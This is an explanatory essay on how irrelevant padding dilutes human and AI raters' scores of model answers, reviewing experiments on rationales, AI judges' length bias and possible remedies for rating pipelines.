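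Requiring reasons can improve judgments. For *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues collected more than 10,000 judgments of how relevant web pages were to search topics. They found that judges were more reliable when they had to support each rating with a rationale. However, these judges had to say whether a page was relevant, so the task directed them to look for useful material. The interview in the 1989 experiment gave participants no such direction.

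Wang and colleagues' data show that raters who must give reasons don't always hedge. Raters at the company Scale AI, who judged general, scientific and coding answers, often called one answer clearly better. Raters at another company, Translated, who judged answers in languages other than English, more often chose "slightly better". Both groups wrote reasons, so that requirement can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual requests were easier and so produced answers of more similar quality.

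A direct test would need eight groups of ratings, one for each combination of good or bad answers, padding or no padding, and having to justify the score or not. If each score again had an error of one point, about 230 ratings would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase in dilution from 45% to 82%. Detecting an increase a fifth as large would take about 5,700 ratings, which is less than 5% of the number of judgments in Wang and colleagues' data. An AI company could easily run this experiment during its normal work.

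### The same tests with AI graders

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade answers, and researchers can pad the text these models read as easily as the text people read. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, came closest to testing for dilution. Their AI system scored 545 short student responses to questions about workplace and study situations, such as how two students leading a project could have worked better with their group. The researchers chose responses from across the 1-to-5 scale, then added text and scored them again.

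| Text added | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 1.17 |
| A sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | 1.15 |
| A summary of the situation | 3.12 | 1.14 |
| A second copy of the response | 2.82 | 1.12 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 | 1.02 |

If meaningless text had moved every score 45% closer to the middle, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, would have fallen from 1.17 to about 0.64. With the sentence naming the skill and the summary, it fell by only 2% or 3%. Even that may not be an effect of the text, because Walsh and Ivan chose the responses by their original scores. Some of the highest and lowest scores were probably partly luck, so a second scoring would tend to be less extreme anyway.

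The stock phrase reduced the spread of scores by 13% and raised the average, which suggests that weak responses gained more than strong ones. But a promise to be respectful and non-judgmental is relevant to a conflict, so a weak response that includes it may deserve a slightly higher score.

This system was unlikely to show dilution because its AI component looked only for specific features, such as ways of resolving a conflict, and irrelevant text has little effect on that kind of search. A formula fitted to human ratings then turned those features into a score. An AI model asked for an overall impression might respond differently to irrelevant text.

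Several studies find that AI judges favor wordy answers, which isn't the same as dilution. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to be wordier, more assertive or more flattering. When judges chose between the answers, about 35% of the preferences flipped, compared with about 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models that are now well behind the best available. Because the researchers changed only the losing answers, the flips could come from a preference for wordiness or from dilution, since both would raise a bad answer's score.

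AI judges also differ in whether they prefer longer answers. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including a Llama model, preferred answers that had been lengthened without being improved. Claude somewhat preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. All of them still preferred a complete answer to a truncated one.

The AI result that looks most like dilution comes from medicine. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) added irrelevant text to case descriptions and tested whether AI models judged the information sufficient to settle each case. The additions averaged only about eight tokens, or a few words, and did not change the correct verdict. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models still tended to judge the cases with added text undeterminable. Reasoning greatly reduced this tendency, but some of it remained in certain settings with longer additions.

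More thinking made the models less sensitive to useless text, whereas people held accountable in the 1989 study thought in more complex ways but let irrelevant details dilute their judgments more. The comparison is loose, because a model that reasons before answering is not preparing to defend itself to an interviewer, and the models were judging medical cases rather than the quality of answers.

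Irrelevant text doesn't always matter, even without special precautions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that completely irrelevant context barely changed how accurately most AI judges identified unsafe material. Accuracy counts only right and wrong classifications, so it could miss a loss of confidence too small to change a verdict.

AI graders can give middling scores even when no padding has been added, so such scores alone are not evidence of dilution. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), AI models graded essays without added padding on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than human graders did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports similar compression of the scale. To measure dilution, researchers must therefore compare the same grader's scores for padded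 and plain versions of each answer.

### What might help

Raters could mark irrelevant passages before scoring. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes a similar practice in which raters must highlight the passages that cause problems. Whether this reduces dilution in rating is untested. People in Kemmelmeier's experiments had to remove the useless facts, not just identify them, which suggests that one person should mark the padding and another should score the answer without it. The original answer would then need a separate score for conciseness, because padding is a fault. The marker could also remove something useful, such as a warning about a medicine's side effects that looks like padding to someone without medical training.

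The case for warning human raters that nobody has vouched for the content is likewise only inferred from laboratory studies, where such warnings had mixed results. Instructions that list irrelevance as a fault already give much the same warning, so a separate warning may add little. Tripathi and colleagues told AI judges to assess only whether answers followed formatting rules and not to be influenced by length. The judges still favoured wordier and more assertive answers when comparing two that followed the rules equally well. The instructions were not enough, but without a comparison group that lacked them, we can't tell whether they helped.

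Researchers can also check raters against known answers. The 16 raters in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had to agree with the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs before starting work. This is a form of outcome accountability, but nobody has tested whether it reduces dilution. The check can detect dilution only if the practice pairs contain padding, because without it even a rater with severe dilution would almost always pass. If all 20 pairs were like the two padded answers in the illustration, a rater with severe dilution would pass about 22% of the time, but one with moderate dilution would still pass more than 99% of the time.

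When AI judges scored answers separately instead of comparing them, flipped preferences fell from 35% to 9%. Separate scoring makes the judges less likely to favor wordy answers, but it may not reduce dilution. A person comparing two equally padded answers can look for the difference between them, while a person scoring each one alone has to place it on a scale, where the middle is an easy choice.

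Developers can also correct the reward model instead of the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models extra training to score an answer that raters had chosen above a rejected answer rewritten to be wordier, vaguer or otherwise worse. Across the five features, this reduced the models' disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement for length was only 3.4 percentage points, and disagreement over lists and flattery rose slightly. The study tested this method as a remedy for rewarding the wrong features, but the method cannot recover differences between good and bad answers that raters failed to record.

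The most promising change may be to ask raters for only the main reason for their choice. The research-report raters gave theirs in one to three sentences, while Wang and colleagues' raters had to be as detailed as possible about every answer. Raters who must name only the deciding reason don't need to find a use for the padding. Kutlu and colleagues' results show that requiring a rationale can make judgments more reliable, but it is an inference that a short reason would produce less dilution than a long one. A company could test this by randomly assigning its raters to write either a short reason or a detailed one about the same padded answers.
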